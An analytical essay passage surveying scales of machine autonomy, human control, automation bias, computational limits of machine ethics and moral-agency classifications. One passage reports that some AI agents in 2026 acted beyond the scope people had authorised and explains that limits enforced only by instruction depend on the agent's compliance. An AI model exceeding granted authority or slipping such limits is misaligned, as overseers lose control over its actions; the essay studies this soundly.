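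The concept of prior control can become too broad, however. The chapter counts choosing a machine's training examples as prior control, and suggests that if a machine learned all its values from humans, one might argue that humans indirectly control its moral decisions. But while the captain knew that his torpedo would hit a frigate, the person who picks the training pictures usually can't foresee what the machine will do with a picture unlike any of them. If training counts as control in the same sense, a machine could make every moral decision by itself and still be under "meaningful human control", so that term would no longer exclude much.

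The definition also excludes too much, because it rules out any autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Read strictly, it would exclude the triage score and the software that labels craft as hostile, even though the chapter elsewhere approves of systems that help commanders by predicting risks and estimating collateral damage.

Eight soldiers tried out the idea in a virtual reality laboratory, walking on a treadmill through a search-and-rescue mission with robots. Some of them considered meaningful control important but did not want the heavier workload of approving many of the robots' actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. The trial was small and early, but the complaint about workload is a reason to doubt that more approvals always mean more control.

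### Scales for AI agents

The newest scales concern AI agents, software systems that use an AI model to take actions such as browsing the web or running code. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement. Each of their five levels corresponds to a different role for the user. To compare the levels, they imagine one agent, with the same model and tools at every level, whose user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

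| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, operator | Suggests searches and summarises pages while the user does the research | Direct everything |
| 2, collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads reports while the user analyses the data | Edit the plan and take over any task |
| 3, consultant | Plans and does the research, asking which areas to explore further | Pause the agent, comment and request changes |
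| 4, approver | Does the research, stopping only for things like passwords and sign-offs | Approve or refuse |
| 5, observer | Produces the whole report alone | Read the activity log or shut the agent off |

The agent's abilities are the same in every row, so Feng and his co-authors conclude that autonomy can be a design decision and need not rise with capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a program that can only use a calculator has a lot if it processes figures all day without supervision. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same five levels and requires stricter governance at the higher ones.

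A level on this scale doesn't necessarily show how much is left to people, because the "user" is whoever makes the initial request, and that can be another AI agent. If one agent directs every step of another, the second agent is at level 1, the lowest level of autonomy, even if no person is involved.

Readers who move between scales can also misread the labels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng's levels, which are named for the user's role, with an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which is named for the AI's. At level 2 of the Morris scale, a "consultant" is an AI that helps when a human calls on it, but at level 3 of Feng's, it is a human who advises while the agent leads. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) has its own five levels, AL0 to AL4, and relates them to ranges on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

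Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's level of autonomy with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If not, a user begins to help, at first only by giving or refusing approval, and becomes more involved in each round until the agent succeeds. The agent's level then depends on how involved the user had to be.

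This partly undoes the separation of autonomy from capability. An agent that needs help because its developers made it stop and ask could receive the same level as one that needs help because it isn't very good at the task. The same agent could also be at level 5 on easy tasks and level 3 on hard ones.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face grade agents by how much the AI model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between branches of the program, which tools to use, and whether to take another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They argue that the risks to people grow as users give up more control, and that agents at the highest level should therefore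 not be developed. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported a massive Soviet missile attack and people averted disaster by checking other sources.

The example supports keeping people in a position to check, at least where a mistake would be catastrophic. It is weaker support for the claim that nobody should build a fully autonomous agent for any purpose. Feng and his co-authors think that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but that careful development may be justified in an environment where the agent cannot affect the outside world.

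### How much autonomy users give agents

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, analysed sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which can ask for permission before acting or run with all its actions approved automatically. New users chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

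The typical turn lasted less than a minute, but the longest ones, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

One plausible reading of the figures is that as people gain experience, they move from being in the loop, where they approve each step, to being on the loop, where they intervene when something looks wrong. This could be sensible delegation or growing complacency with a few more interruptions, and counts of approvals and interruptions aren't enough to determine which. The figures also come from one company's product, used for work where many mistakes are easy to undo, so they may not apply to agents that handle money or medical records.

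Levels of autonomy record the autonomy that users granted. An agent can exercise more than that, as some AI agents did in 2026 when they acted beyond the scope that people had authorised. Whether an agent can exceed its level depends heavily on how developers enforce the limit. If the software cannot send a payment until someone clicks a button, the agent has to bypass the button. If the developers have only instructed the agent to ask before doing anything important, the limit depends on the agent's compliance and its judgement of what is important.

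Feng and his co-authors suggest certificates that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. Developers would have to show an outside body that the agent behaves at that level "and no higher". A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, since either might change the agent's behaviour. Even then, a test can only show how the agent behaved during the test.

### When control is only nominal

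The main objection to all these scales is that they record who has the authority to decide, but people may not use that authority. A supervisor who trusts the machine too much, or has no time to act, may formally be in the loop while the machine in effect decides.

There is good experimental evidence that people trust automated aids too much. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students watch gauges in a simulated flight. The gauges were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events. When the gauges showed that the aid's recommendation was wrong, students still followed it about 65% of the time.

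The human supervisors did much worse than people working without a machine, but their supervision was still useful. They caught more than half of the events that the aid alone would have missed.

People can over-trust a machine even after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 followed the robot instead of following the exit signs or leaving the way they had come in, although half of them had just watched it get lost.

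Lack of time is a separate problem. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. At 30 metres a second, a normal motorway speed, the slowest would have travelled more than 700 metres. An SAE level 3 car that asks for help three seconds before a collision nominally returns the decision to its driver, but many drivers could not act on it in time. Ito points out that a supervising driver may still be responsible for the accident, a position known in the literature as the "moral crumple zone".

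Supervisors may also fail because they don't understand what the machine is doing. In 1994, the first officer of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally switched the autopilot into a mode for abandoning the landing. He pushed the nose down to continue the approach while the autopilot adjusted the tail to bring the nose up, and the aircraft crashed even though the crew had the authority to overrule the autopilot at any time.

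One reply is that over-trust depends on design and can be reduced. In a 1993 study, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people several flight tasks at once while an automatic system monitored the engines. People caught only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, but about 80% when its reliability kept changing. This suggests that inattention is partly a response to how the machine behaves, although making a machine erratic would not be a practical remedy. In a later experiment, Skitka and her colleagues found that people made fewer errors from over-trust when they expected to have to justify their accuracy or overall performance.

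Another reply is that deferring to a machine is sometimes correct. If a diagnostic program is right more often than the doctor, a doctor who overrules it freely may harm more patients. In Ito's words, "It is a huge risk to override a machine and then be wrong." Feng and his co-authors also accept that involving users may make the result worse when the information is too complex for them to follow. This is a fair defence of trusting the machine, but anyone who makes it accepts that the person contributes little to the decision, and so concedes the objection to the scales.

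Designers can also have people contribute earlier, when they have time to think, as advocates of prior control recommend. That would help the driver and the drone operator, who have to act in seconds. It would not help the man in the emergency department much, because somebody has to notice his chest pain on the day.

It is possible to test how much of a decision an approver really makes. Airport security services project images of fake weapons onto the X-ray pictures of real bags and record how often the screeners spot them. A hospital could do the same with its triage system by occasionally inserting a wrong suggestion, with a safeguard to stop it from reaching a patient. If the nurses approve nearly all of these suggestions, the system is operating somewhere near level 7, even if its manual describes it as level 4.

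## The complexity of the machine's decisions

Two machines can work with equally little human help yet differ greatly in how much information they must take in and interpret. In a greenhouse, one machine might open a vent at 25 degrees, while another photographs every tomato plant, diagnoses its diseases and sprays it. If nobody supervises either machine, both are at level 10 of the ten-level scale.

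"Complexity" can describe a machine, meaning how much it senses, how many things it can do, and how elaborate the procedure connecting them is. It can also describe a problem, meaning how much computation any machine would need to solve it. A simple machine can face a hard problem. For example, a tripwire mine is very simple, but it may be very difficult to determine whether the person walking into the wire is a legitimate target.

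### Autonomous power

Hellström ranks machines by autonomous power, which he defines as "the amount and level of actions, interactions and decisions" that an agent can perform on its own. He wanted to identify the military robots that call for moral scrutiny, and independence alone was not enough to distinguish them because a landmine is also highly independent.

Actions are the ways an agent can affect the world. Interactions cover its awareness of its surroundings and its ability to adapt. Decisions depend on the algorithm that controls what the agent does in different situations, so an agent has more autonomous power if the route from its sensors to its actions is more complicated, or if it can learn from experience. A landmine is very limited in all three. It can only explode, its trigger has two states, and its one rule is to explode when the trigger goes off.

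Hellström's definition of autonomous power is deliberately vague and has no rule for combining its parts. An old-fashioned welding robot in a car factory may have hundreds of movements, but it repeats them in a fixed order and senses almost nothing. AlphaGo had a very complex way of choosing its moves, but it could only place stones on a board. Which of them has more autonomous power depends on how much weight one gives to actions relative to decisions.

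Autonomous power is also a capacity, so it is more stable than a level of automation. Samsung's SGR-1, a sentry gun for the Korean Demilitarized Zone, has a manual mode and an automatic mode in which it fires by itself. An operator who switches it to manual lowers its level of automation, but the gun presumably keeps its autonomous power, because it could still do everything on its own if the operator switched it back.

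### Hellström's chart

Hellström plots weapons and robots on a chart of autonomous power against lethality. Lethality is a device's physical ability to kill when used as intended, which one could think of as the expected number of deaths. A Boeing 767 is not very lethal in this sense, even though someone could use it to kill thousands of people.

| Device | What it does on its own | Autonomous power | Lethality |
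| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crossbow | Sends the arrow to the target | Just above zero | Lower than a bomb's |
| Ordinary bomb | Explodes in response to its surroundings | A little more than a crossbow | Higher than a crossbow's |
| SWORDS, an armed ground robot | Little, since a soldier steers it and fires by remote control | Low | Fairly high |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Finds its way round a room and cleans it | High, at least in future versions | Low |
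| Cruise missile | Navigates to its target | Higher than most weapons | High |
| Phalanx and SGR-1 | Detect, classify and fire at targets | Higher than a cruise missile | Higher than the Terminator's, for the Phalanx |
| Fictional humanoids such as R2-D2 and the Terminator | Roughly what a person could do | Close to a human's | Lower than the Phalanx's, for the Terminator |

The Tomahawk cruise missile has a good deal of autonomous power even though people choose its target before launch. It tracks its own movements, compares the height of the ground below with a stored map, and, near the end of its flight, compares camera images with stored pictures of the target area. A mine is the opposite case, since nobody chooses its victim but it does almost no computation.

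The Phalanx, a machine gun on a rotating base, defends ships against missiles. In automatic mode, it searches for targets, evaluates and tracks them, and opens fire without an operator. The SGR-1 uses a laser range finder, thermal cameras and very-low-light cameras to watch for people. It can carry a machine gun or a device that makes enough noise to leave intruders nauseous on the ground.

Hellström draws a dotted line on the chart around the robots he thinks most need ethical discussion, which are those that can kill and have enough autonomous power to do so through their own decision algorithms. He leaves out SWORDS because a soldier fires its weapons, and the vacuum cleaner because it has almost no ability to kill.

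Hellström says that he placed the devices intuitively, using two vague concepts, that the axes need not be linear, and that people can dispute the exact positions. Some positions look odd. If a crossbow has a little autonomous power because the arrow flies to the target without further help, then so does a thrown stone. The Phalanx ranks above the Terminator for lethality, although it is meant to shoot down missiles, which have nobody on board. By Hellström's definition, its expected number of deaths should be fairly low. The chart shows that the two quantities can vary separately, but it is too imprecise for close comparisons.

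### The same automation on a harder task

A level of automation does not measure how much autonomous power a task requires. Hellström points out that a machine may do all of the analysis itself, whether that is trivial or requires experience, learning and a grasp of the whole situation. Sheridan included task complexity, which he called "task entropy", in a 1992 study of automation, but he did not build it explicitly into his scale.

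The Phalanx and the SGR-1 can each do everything from sensing to firing by themselves, but they have to judge different things. The Phalanx's computer judges approaching objects by their speed and direction. Over open sea, very little except a missile comes straight at a ship at several hundred metres a second, so these two measurements help a great deal in identifying one. The SGR-1, a sentry gun, has to judge people. Someone walking across the zone at night might be a raider, a defector or a lost farmer, and speed and direction are not much help in telling which.

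The gun's owners can make its task easy again by treating everyone in the zone as an intruder. The gun is still no better at recognising intruders, and its owners have accepted in advance that it may shoot the farmer.

Comparing a machine's autonomous power with the power its task requires may be more informative than looking at either alone. A thermostat has almost no autonomous power, but its task requires almost none. A gun that must distinguish defectors from raiders using only a heat sensor has more autonomous power than a thermostat, but is far less fit for its task.

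### How long a task an AI model can finish alone

Hellström offers no way to quantify autonomous power, but researchers now measure something close to one part of it, the length of the tasks an AI model can complete unaided. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon may need only five minutes for a task that would take a person an hour.

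METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). The horizon had been doubling about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

By May 2026, METR's tasks were too short to measure the strongest models reliably. Its time-horizon estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. METR also described its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. The true time horizons of the strongest models are therefore unknown, though evidently long.

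A time horizon is only a partial measure of complexity. Longer tasks usually involve more decisions that depend on one another, but proofreading a telephone directory takes a person days and requires hardly any judgement. The tasks used to measure time horizons also have outcomes that somebody can score, which most moral problems do not. A 50% success rate would be far too low for a machine that decides whom to shoot.

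### Tractable and intractable problems

Computational complexity is how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) applies this idea to moral theories.

Suppose a customer wants the best possible salad. If she could judge each ingredient separately, a thousand ingredients would take a thousand tastes. But she may find sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple disgusting together even if each is delicious on its own. If any combination might surprise her, she has to consider them all to be sure of finding the best. With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 possible salads. At one salad a second, imagining them all would take her about 34 years.

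A faster customer can't handle many more ingredients. At a billion salads a second, 50 ingredients would take her 13 days and 60 would take about 37 years. (Stenseke's text gives 37 billion years, which is the figure for one salad a second.) This is why computer scientists count the steps a method needs, which are the same on any computer, rather than the seconds.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. They call it intractable if every method needs a number of steps that grows like 2ⁿ or faster. Stenseke acknowledges that this convention is rough. A problem that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps counts as tractable, although nobody could solve any but the smallest cases, and an intractable problem can still be solved if it stays small. For example, a customer choosing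 from five salad ingredients can quickly consider every possible salad.

### Checking an act and comparing plans

A rescue robot in a collapsed building might have to decide whether to lift a beam. If it checks this one act against a list of rules, the number of checks grows in proportion to the length of the list, so 100 rules require 100 checks and 200 rules require 200.

Now suppose that the robot has to find the plan with the best outcome, and that each plan has ten steps with ten options at each step. There are 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, possible plans. A computer that evaluates a million plans a second would need nearly three hours to evaluate them all. With four more steps in each plan, it would need about three years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more steps in the same time.

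The example compares one act with whole plans, and most of the computation comes from the planning. If the robot only had to choose the best of ten single acts by their outcomes, it would make ten evaluations. The example therefore does not show that following rules is easy and weighing outcomes is hard.

Stenseke separates these cases. He first gives the machine an "oracle" that instantly reveals how good the outcome of any act or plan would be, so the machine only has to compare them. He also assumes the machine can perform each act at most once, which makes the numbers smaller than in the rescue example. They still grow quickly, as this table shows for 4, 10 and 20 available acts.

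| What the machine compares | 4 acts | 10 acts | 20 acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single acts | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Plans of one or two acts, in any order | 10 | 55 | 210 |
| Plans of any length, in any order | 15 | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |
| Plans of any length, where order matters | 64 | 9,864,100 | About 6.6 billion billion |

Order often does matter. Propping up the ceiling and then lifting the beam is a different plan from lifting the beam first.

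### What Stenseke found about moral theories

Real machines have no oracle, so a machine that judges acts by their consequences must also predict those consequences. One standard tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of how some events make others more or less likely. In Stenseke's example, a public holiday affects how many operators are working at a railway station. Rain and the number of operators both affect how stressed the operators are, and their stress affects the chance of a runaway trolley. Computing exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every network, and most computer scientists think none exists. Approximating the probabilities is also NP-hard in general. Exact probabilities can be computed quickly for some simple networks, such as a single chain of causes, but real situations may not have such a simple structure.

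If the machine can observe only part of a changing world and has to plan for an unlimited future, finding the best policy is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can find it in every case, however long it runs.

Rules seem at first to require much less computation. Stenseke reports a study by Lindner and colleagues on how hard it is to determine whether a plan is morally permissible. For two rule-based theories, the work grows in proportion to the size of the problem. For utilitarianism, which tells agents to bring about the most well-being, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Computer scientists generally believe that such problems can take an unreasonable amount of time. The results differ because someone can check a plan for forbidden acts without looking at any other plan, but a utilitarian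 has to know whether another plan would be better.

Stenseke rejects the common view that rule-based ethics is computationally simpler. A rule such as "in situation X, do Y" takes almost no time to follow once the machine knows that it is in situation X and that Y is right every time X occurs. Establishing those two things is the hard part. For a self-driving car, "do not harm others" mostly means not hitting them, but a robot in a classroom could harm a child in countless ways and would need to recognise them all.

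He illustrates the problem with the Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would like others to treat them. A machine could check each act against everyone's preferences. With two possible acts, five preferences per person and 8 billion people, this takes 80 billion computations, which a modern computer can easily do. But nobody knows the preferences of 8 billion people. Counting computations doesn't account for this missing information, so a moral problem can be computationally tractable but impossible to solve in practice.

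A machine could also learn to behave well from examples, which Stenseke connects with virtue ethics, the tradition that emphasises character and practice. A trained machine may respond very quickly, but the heavy computation then happens during training. No learning method works for every possible world, either. Suppose a program predicts sun or rain for three days. If all eight possible sequences of weather are equally likely, every method of prediction is wrong half the time on average. A method can do better only by assuming something about how the weather behaves. When a machine learns moral behaviour, somebody has to choose such assumptions and defend them.

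Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This is convincing if "perfect" means finding the exact best answer to every problem that can arise under a moral theory, but hardly anyone hopes for that. His results mostly concern the worst case. They show that no method is both fast and always exact, but not that a machine would do badly on the problems it usually meets. He reasonably says that developers should aim for the best possible within limited resources.

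### The robot guard and the railway engineer

Some authors think that the theory of computation has harsher consequences, because some moral problems have a right answer that no machine could reliably find, even with unlimited time. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, argue this with a story about a railway. An engineer with a criminal past, who claims to have reformed, delivers a new control program for the points. She hands over the full source code. A robot guard must decide whether to release her or keep her in custody, because the program might, on some date or after some sequence of signals, send a train onto a track where people are working. Their argument has roughly these steps:

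1. The guard acts rightly if it releases the engineer when her program is safe and holds her when it is malicious.
2. The guard has all the relevant information, and nothing in the situation depends on chance.
3. The guard is a computer, so it can only follow an algorithm.
4. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program will ever carry out a particular instruction.
5. So in some cases the guard will release a guilty engineer, hold an innocent one, or never reach a verdict.

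Step 4 rests on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing's work of 1936 led to the proof that no algorithm can do this for every program. Suppose someone had a perfect checker. They could use it to build a contrary program that takes in any program's code and uses the checker to determine whether that program would stop if given its own code. The contrary program then runs for ever if that program would stop, and stops if it wouldn't. Given its own code, the contrary program would stop if and only if it didn't stop. This is a contradiction, so the perfect checker can't exist.

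A railway controller is not supposed to stop, so Englert et al. consider whether a program will ever carry out a dangerous instruction, rather than whether it will stop. Their proof wraps any given program in a second program, which runs the first for as many steps as there are symbols in the input. If the first program has stopped by then, the second carries out the dangerous instruction. Otherwise it does nothing. Some input will therefore trigger the dangerous instruction if and only if the first program eventually stops, so anyone who could always detect the danger could solve the halting problem. Because the second program always finishes quickly, the guard would face the same problem even if the engineer promised that her program always runs fast.

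The mathematics is sound, but the theorem only rules out a single method that is right about every possible program. It doesn't show that any particular railway controller is impossible to analyse, and engineers do prove that particular programs are safe. Englert and colleagues accept that the bad cases may be rare and artificial, though they add that "most programs" is hard to define when there are infinitely many. The theorem also concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. A program with a fixed amount of memory must eventually stop or repeat itself, so a checker could in principle find out which, although this would take impractically long for any realistic amount of memory.

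Step 1 is doubtful because it makes the guard's conduct right or wrong according to what the program would do, regardless of what the guard could have found out. People don't usually judge each other that way. A judge who frees a suspect because the evidence is too weak has not acted wrongly just because the suspect turns out to be guilty. Similarly, a guard that analyses the code as well as anyone could and follows a sensible rule for doubtful cases may be mistaken without having behaved badly.

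Englert and his co-authors also recommend that the law require makers of intelligent machines to supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification. This would remove most of the difficulty, because checking such a proof is routine, even though finding one may be very hard. A railway that installs only software with a valid proof will reject some safe programs, but it will never install one that breaks the specification. The guard can then release the engineer without anyone having to run her program.

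This remedy has to come early. In a military version of the story, terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving vehicles that travel in convoys, causing crashes that killed hundreds. The army wants drones to land on suspicious vehicles, inspect the autopilot's code and use deadly force if and only if the code is malicious. By then it is too late to ask for a proof, and a mistake in either direction may kill people. The example supports the point Englert and his co-authors set out to make, that nobody should promise such a drone would always judge correctly. They support a ban on autonomous weapons, and worry that governments might cite the theorem to excuse their machines' crimes as unavoidable.

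### The drone that might never decide

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) uses the halting problem to argue for a stronger conclusion, that machines which learn their moral principles from data cannot be moral agents at all. His main example is a military drone committed to destroying military targets, minimising harm to bystanders and respecting international law. The drone is heading for an enemy airbase when civilians gather there, apparently as human shields, so it has to reconsider. If its calculation never ends, it will carry on and strike the base, although it never decided to strike with the civilians there.

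The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent must be able to make a new decision in every situation, in the time available.
2. An artificial agent is a computer, and it faces moral questions of the form "Does this act have a certain moral property, and does it fit my earlier commitments?"
3. Because of the halting problem, no checking machine can determine with certainty whether the agent will answer such a question or calculate for ever.
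4. If the agent has learned its principles from data, people can't read them well enough to find out in some other way.
5. So nobody can guarantee that the agent will always decide, and it is not a moral agent.

Step 3 is the weak point. No checker works for every program, but that doesn't mean nobody can tell whether this drone's program will finish. Many programs clearly will, and knowing this doesn't require solving the halting problem. For example, a program that adds up a list of a thousand numbers will stop after the last one.

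Step 4 doesn't repair this. People can usually tell that a trained neural network will give an answer, even though what it has learned is hard to interpret and they often can't predict the answer itself. A standard image-recognition network carries out a fixed number of multiplications and additions for each picture, whatever it has learned. A language model that writes out its reasoning could in principle go on indefinitely, but developers set a maximum length.

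The argument also shifts from the requirement that the agent always decide (step 1) to the objection that nobody can guarantee it will (step 5). An agent might always decide even if nobody could prove beforehand that it would. Nobody can prove this of a human officer either, and Passamonti does not disqualify officers. He says a human operator would always reach a decision, even if only to continue as before, but he gives no argument for this, and people do sometimes freeze.

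### Human limits, approximations and time limits

Humans are limited too, so it seems unfair to ask more of machines. This is a good reply to a demand for perfection. People don't compare 10 billion plans before helping a stranger. In a wide range of experimental games that Stenseke cites, people looked on average only about one and a half layers deep into what other players thought about them. If such shallow reasoning doesn't stop people from being moral agents, then the intractability of a problem alone can't disqualify a machine from being one.

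Englert and colleagues deliberately make no claim about whether a human guard would do better than the robot. If human thought is a kind of computation, the theorem applies to people as well. If it isn't, the theorem might not apply to them, but someone would still have to show that people are good at detecting malicious code. The evidence from ordinary software bugs is not encouraging.

Computational limits can even improve a machine's behaviour. In one result that Stenseke discusses, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat, and both know the number of rounds. Perfectly rational players cheat in every round. Each expects the other to cheat in the last round, when nobody can retaliate, so neither gains by cooperating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. But if the players' memories are too small to count the rounds, cooperation becomes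 a stable outcome.

Comparing machines with people has limits, however. Different people make different mistakes, whereas a flaw in a drone's program is present in every drone that runs it. And if people are bad at a certain kind of decision, this may be a reason for nobody to make it, rather than to delegate it to a machine.

A second reply is that an approximate answer is often good enough. The owner of a salad bar doesn't expect anyone to find the optimum, and most people think that morality requires acceptable conduct, not the best possible. Stenseke objects that someone then has to define "good enough". If the best available outcome is worth 100 and the best approximation only 50, mathematics can't show whether 50 is acceptable. That is a moral question, and the answer may differ for a car and a classroom robot.

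For some problems, even finding a solution that is guaranteed to be close to the best one is intractable. One example is a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where unwatched children may misbehave and the manager has to keep deciding where to send each babysitter to minimise mischief. In its general form, this problem is so hard that no fast method is guaranteed to find a schedule anywhere near the best. But intractability only rules out a guarantee that covers every case. Kindergartens keep mischief to a tolerable level every day without such a guarantee, and people have always had to make decisions without one.

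A time limit is the simplest remedy for a machine that might calculate forever. Passamonti's drone could have a timer that aborts the mission if the drone hasn't finished reconsidering within two seconds. The drone would then always do something definite, and the civilians would be safer. He might fairly answer that an automatic abort is not the drone's decision, but that is a different problem from a bomb falling because a calculation didn't end.

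A timer helps the robot guard less. When its time runs out, the guard must still release the engineer or hold her, and in some cases it will be wrong, so the timer only replaces endless delay with occasional error. Somebody also has to choose in advance what each machine does when its time runs out. This is fairly easy for the drone, since aborting usually does less harm than killing a crowd of civilians. For the guard, the person who sets the timer has to choose between risking a train crash and risking locking up an innocent woman, without having seen her code.

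## Scales of moral agency

AlphaGo's moves were complex decisions but not moral ones, so some scales instead rank machines by how closely they resemble a human moral agent. The best known, by the philosopher James Moor, distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent.

### Moor's four kinds

The weakest kind is the ethical-impact agent, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor (2009) gives the example of a digital watch that encourages its owner to be on time for appointments. Nearly every machine is an ethical-impact agent. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, add the example of a kettle that can burn your hand, though they point out that "agent" is an odd word for something that doesn't act in any meaningful sense.

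Moor's other example is the robot camel jockey. Camel owners in the Gulf States used to race with child jockeys because camels run faster with a light rider. The University of Oxford (2017) cites an enthusiastic claim that every robot jockey means one Sudanese boy freed from slavery and sent home. But this benefit depends on what people do with the boy. If a camel owner bought a robot and put the boy to other forced work, the same robot would have a much worse impact.

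A machine's impact can also change from good to bad while its design stays the same. Moor imagines a program that stores only the last two digits of each year, and so treats dates after 2000 as earlier than dates in the 1990s. A pension office using such a program might pay everyone correctly in 1999 but incorrectly in 2001.

An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine, for example, has to give out the right amount of money. It checks that the customer has the funds and often limits daily withdrawals. Moor also includes cockpit devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground or another plane, and *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (Moor, 2006) includes autopilots. Formosa and Ryan's example is a kettle made safer by a circuit breaker that turns it off if it draws too much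 current. Moor describes implicit agents as having a kind of built-in virtue, but they can also have built-in vices. For example, a virus can turn a home computer into a "spam zombie" that sends junk email to thousands of people.

An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about various situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor wants such agents to act from ethics, not merely according to it. A cash machine behaves as an honest clerk would, but it does not take honesty into account. The distinction resembles Kant's between a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because cheating is bad for business and one who does so because it is right. In *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, Misselhorn (2024) places explicit agents between the two shopkeepers. Unlike the prudent shopkeeper, they process the moral features of a situation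 as moral features, but they have no will or inclinations that could conflict with duty.

Moor's examples of explicit agents are fictional. Isaac Asimov's robots consult three laws before they act, and the First Law forbids them to injure a human being or let one come to harm. Moor notes that this law might oblige a robot to roam the world preventing accidents, or to interfere with any of its owner's plans that involved some risk. He also suggests a practical use for explicit agents, distributing aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina. A robot doing this would have to decide whom to help first, and Moor thinks it might do so more competently and fairly than the human relief effort did in New Orleans.

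A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements, as an explicit agent does, and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (having thoughts that are about things). Normal adult humans are the standard example. Moor thinks machine ethics can make progress without settling the dispute over whether a machine could ever be a full agent. He recommends aiming for explicit agents, because full agents are too ambitious a goal for now and implicit agents are not ambitious enough.

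In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, the roboticist Alan Winfield describes a small step from impact agents to implicit agents, a bigger step to explicit agents, and a huge gulf before full agents.

Explicit agents also differ in how many subjects they can deal with. Formosa and Ryan call Moor's kinds Levels 1 to 4 and divide Level 3 into domain-specific agents (3a) and general-purpose ones (3b). Two domain-specific examples are Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", software meant to keep an armed robot within the laws of war, and MedEthEx, a program by Anderson and Anderson that advises on medical ethics. Neither would be useful in the other's domain. The most capable 3b agent that Formosa and Ryan imagine could handle almost any moral situation, including new ones, and they call it the functional equivalent of a full agent. Its behaviour would not show whether it was at Level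 3 or Level 4, because the remaining difference is in what the machine is.

### Wallach and Allen's two axes

Moor's kinds fall on a single scale, whereas *Moral Machines*, by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, places machines on two axes, autonomy and sensitivity to ethical considerations. Yale Scientific describes autonomy as what a technology has the power to do and sensitivity as which inputs it can use to make decisions. A hammer has neither. A thermostat is sensitive to temperature and has the autonomy to turn on a furnace, but its sensitivity isn't ethical, since it responds the same way whether the house is empty or has a sick child in it.

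Wallach and Allen divide the space into three regions.

| Region | Where the moral work happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operational morality | The designers foresee the situations and build in the responses | A child-safety lock |
| Functional morality | The machine itself can assess and respond to some moral considerations | MedEthEx |
| Full moral agency | The agent has high autonomy and high sensitivity, as people do | An adult human |

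Wallach writes in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that designers of simple applications can anticipate every situation the machine will meet and program a suitable response. According to an article in *Philosophy Now*, machines will need functional morality once designers can no longer predict how the machines will respond to new inputs.

This is a good account of when a machine needs functional morality, but a machine can need it without having it. Consider a program that recommends videos. Its engineers can't predict what it will show a particular teenager, so they lack the foresight that operational morality depends on. Yet the program chooses whatever she is most likely to keep watching, without taking any moral considerations into account. Many of the machines that people worry about are probably like this.

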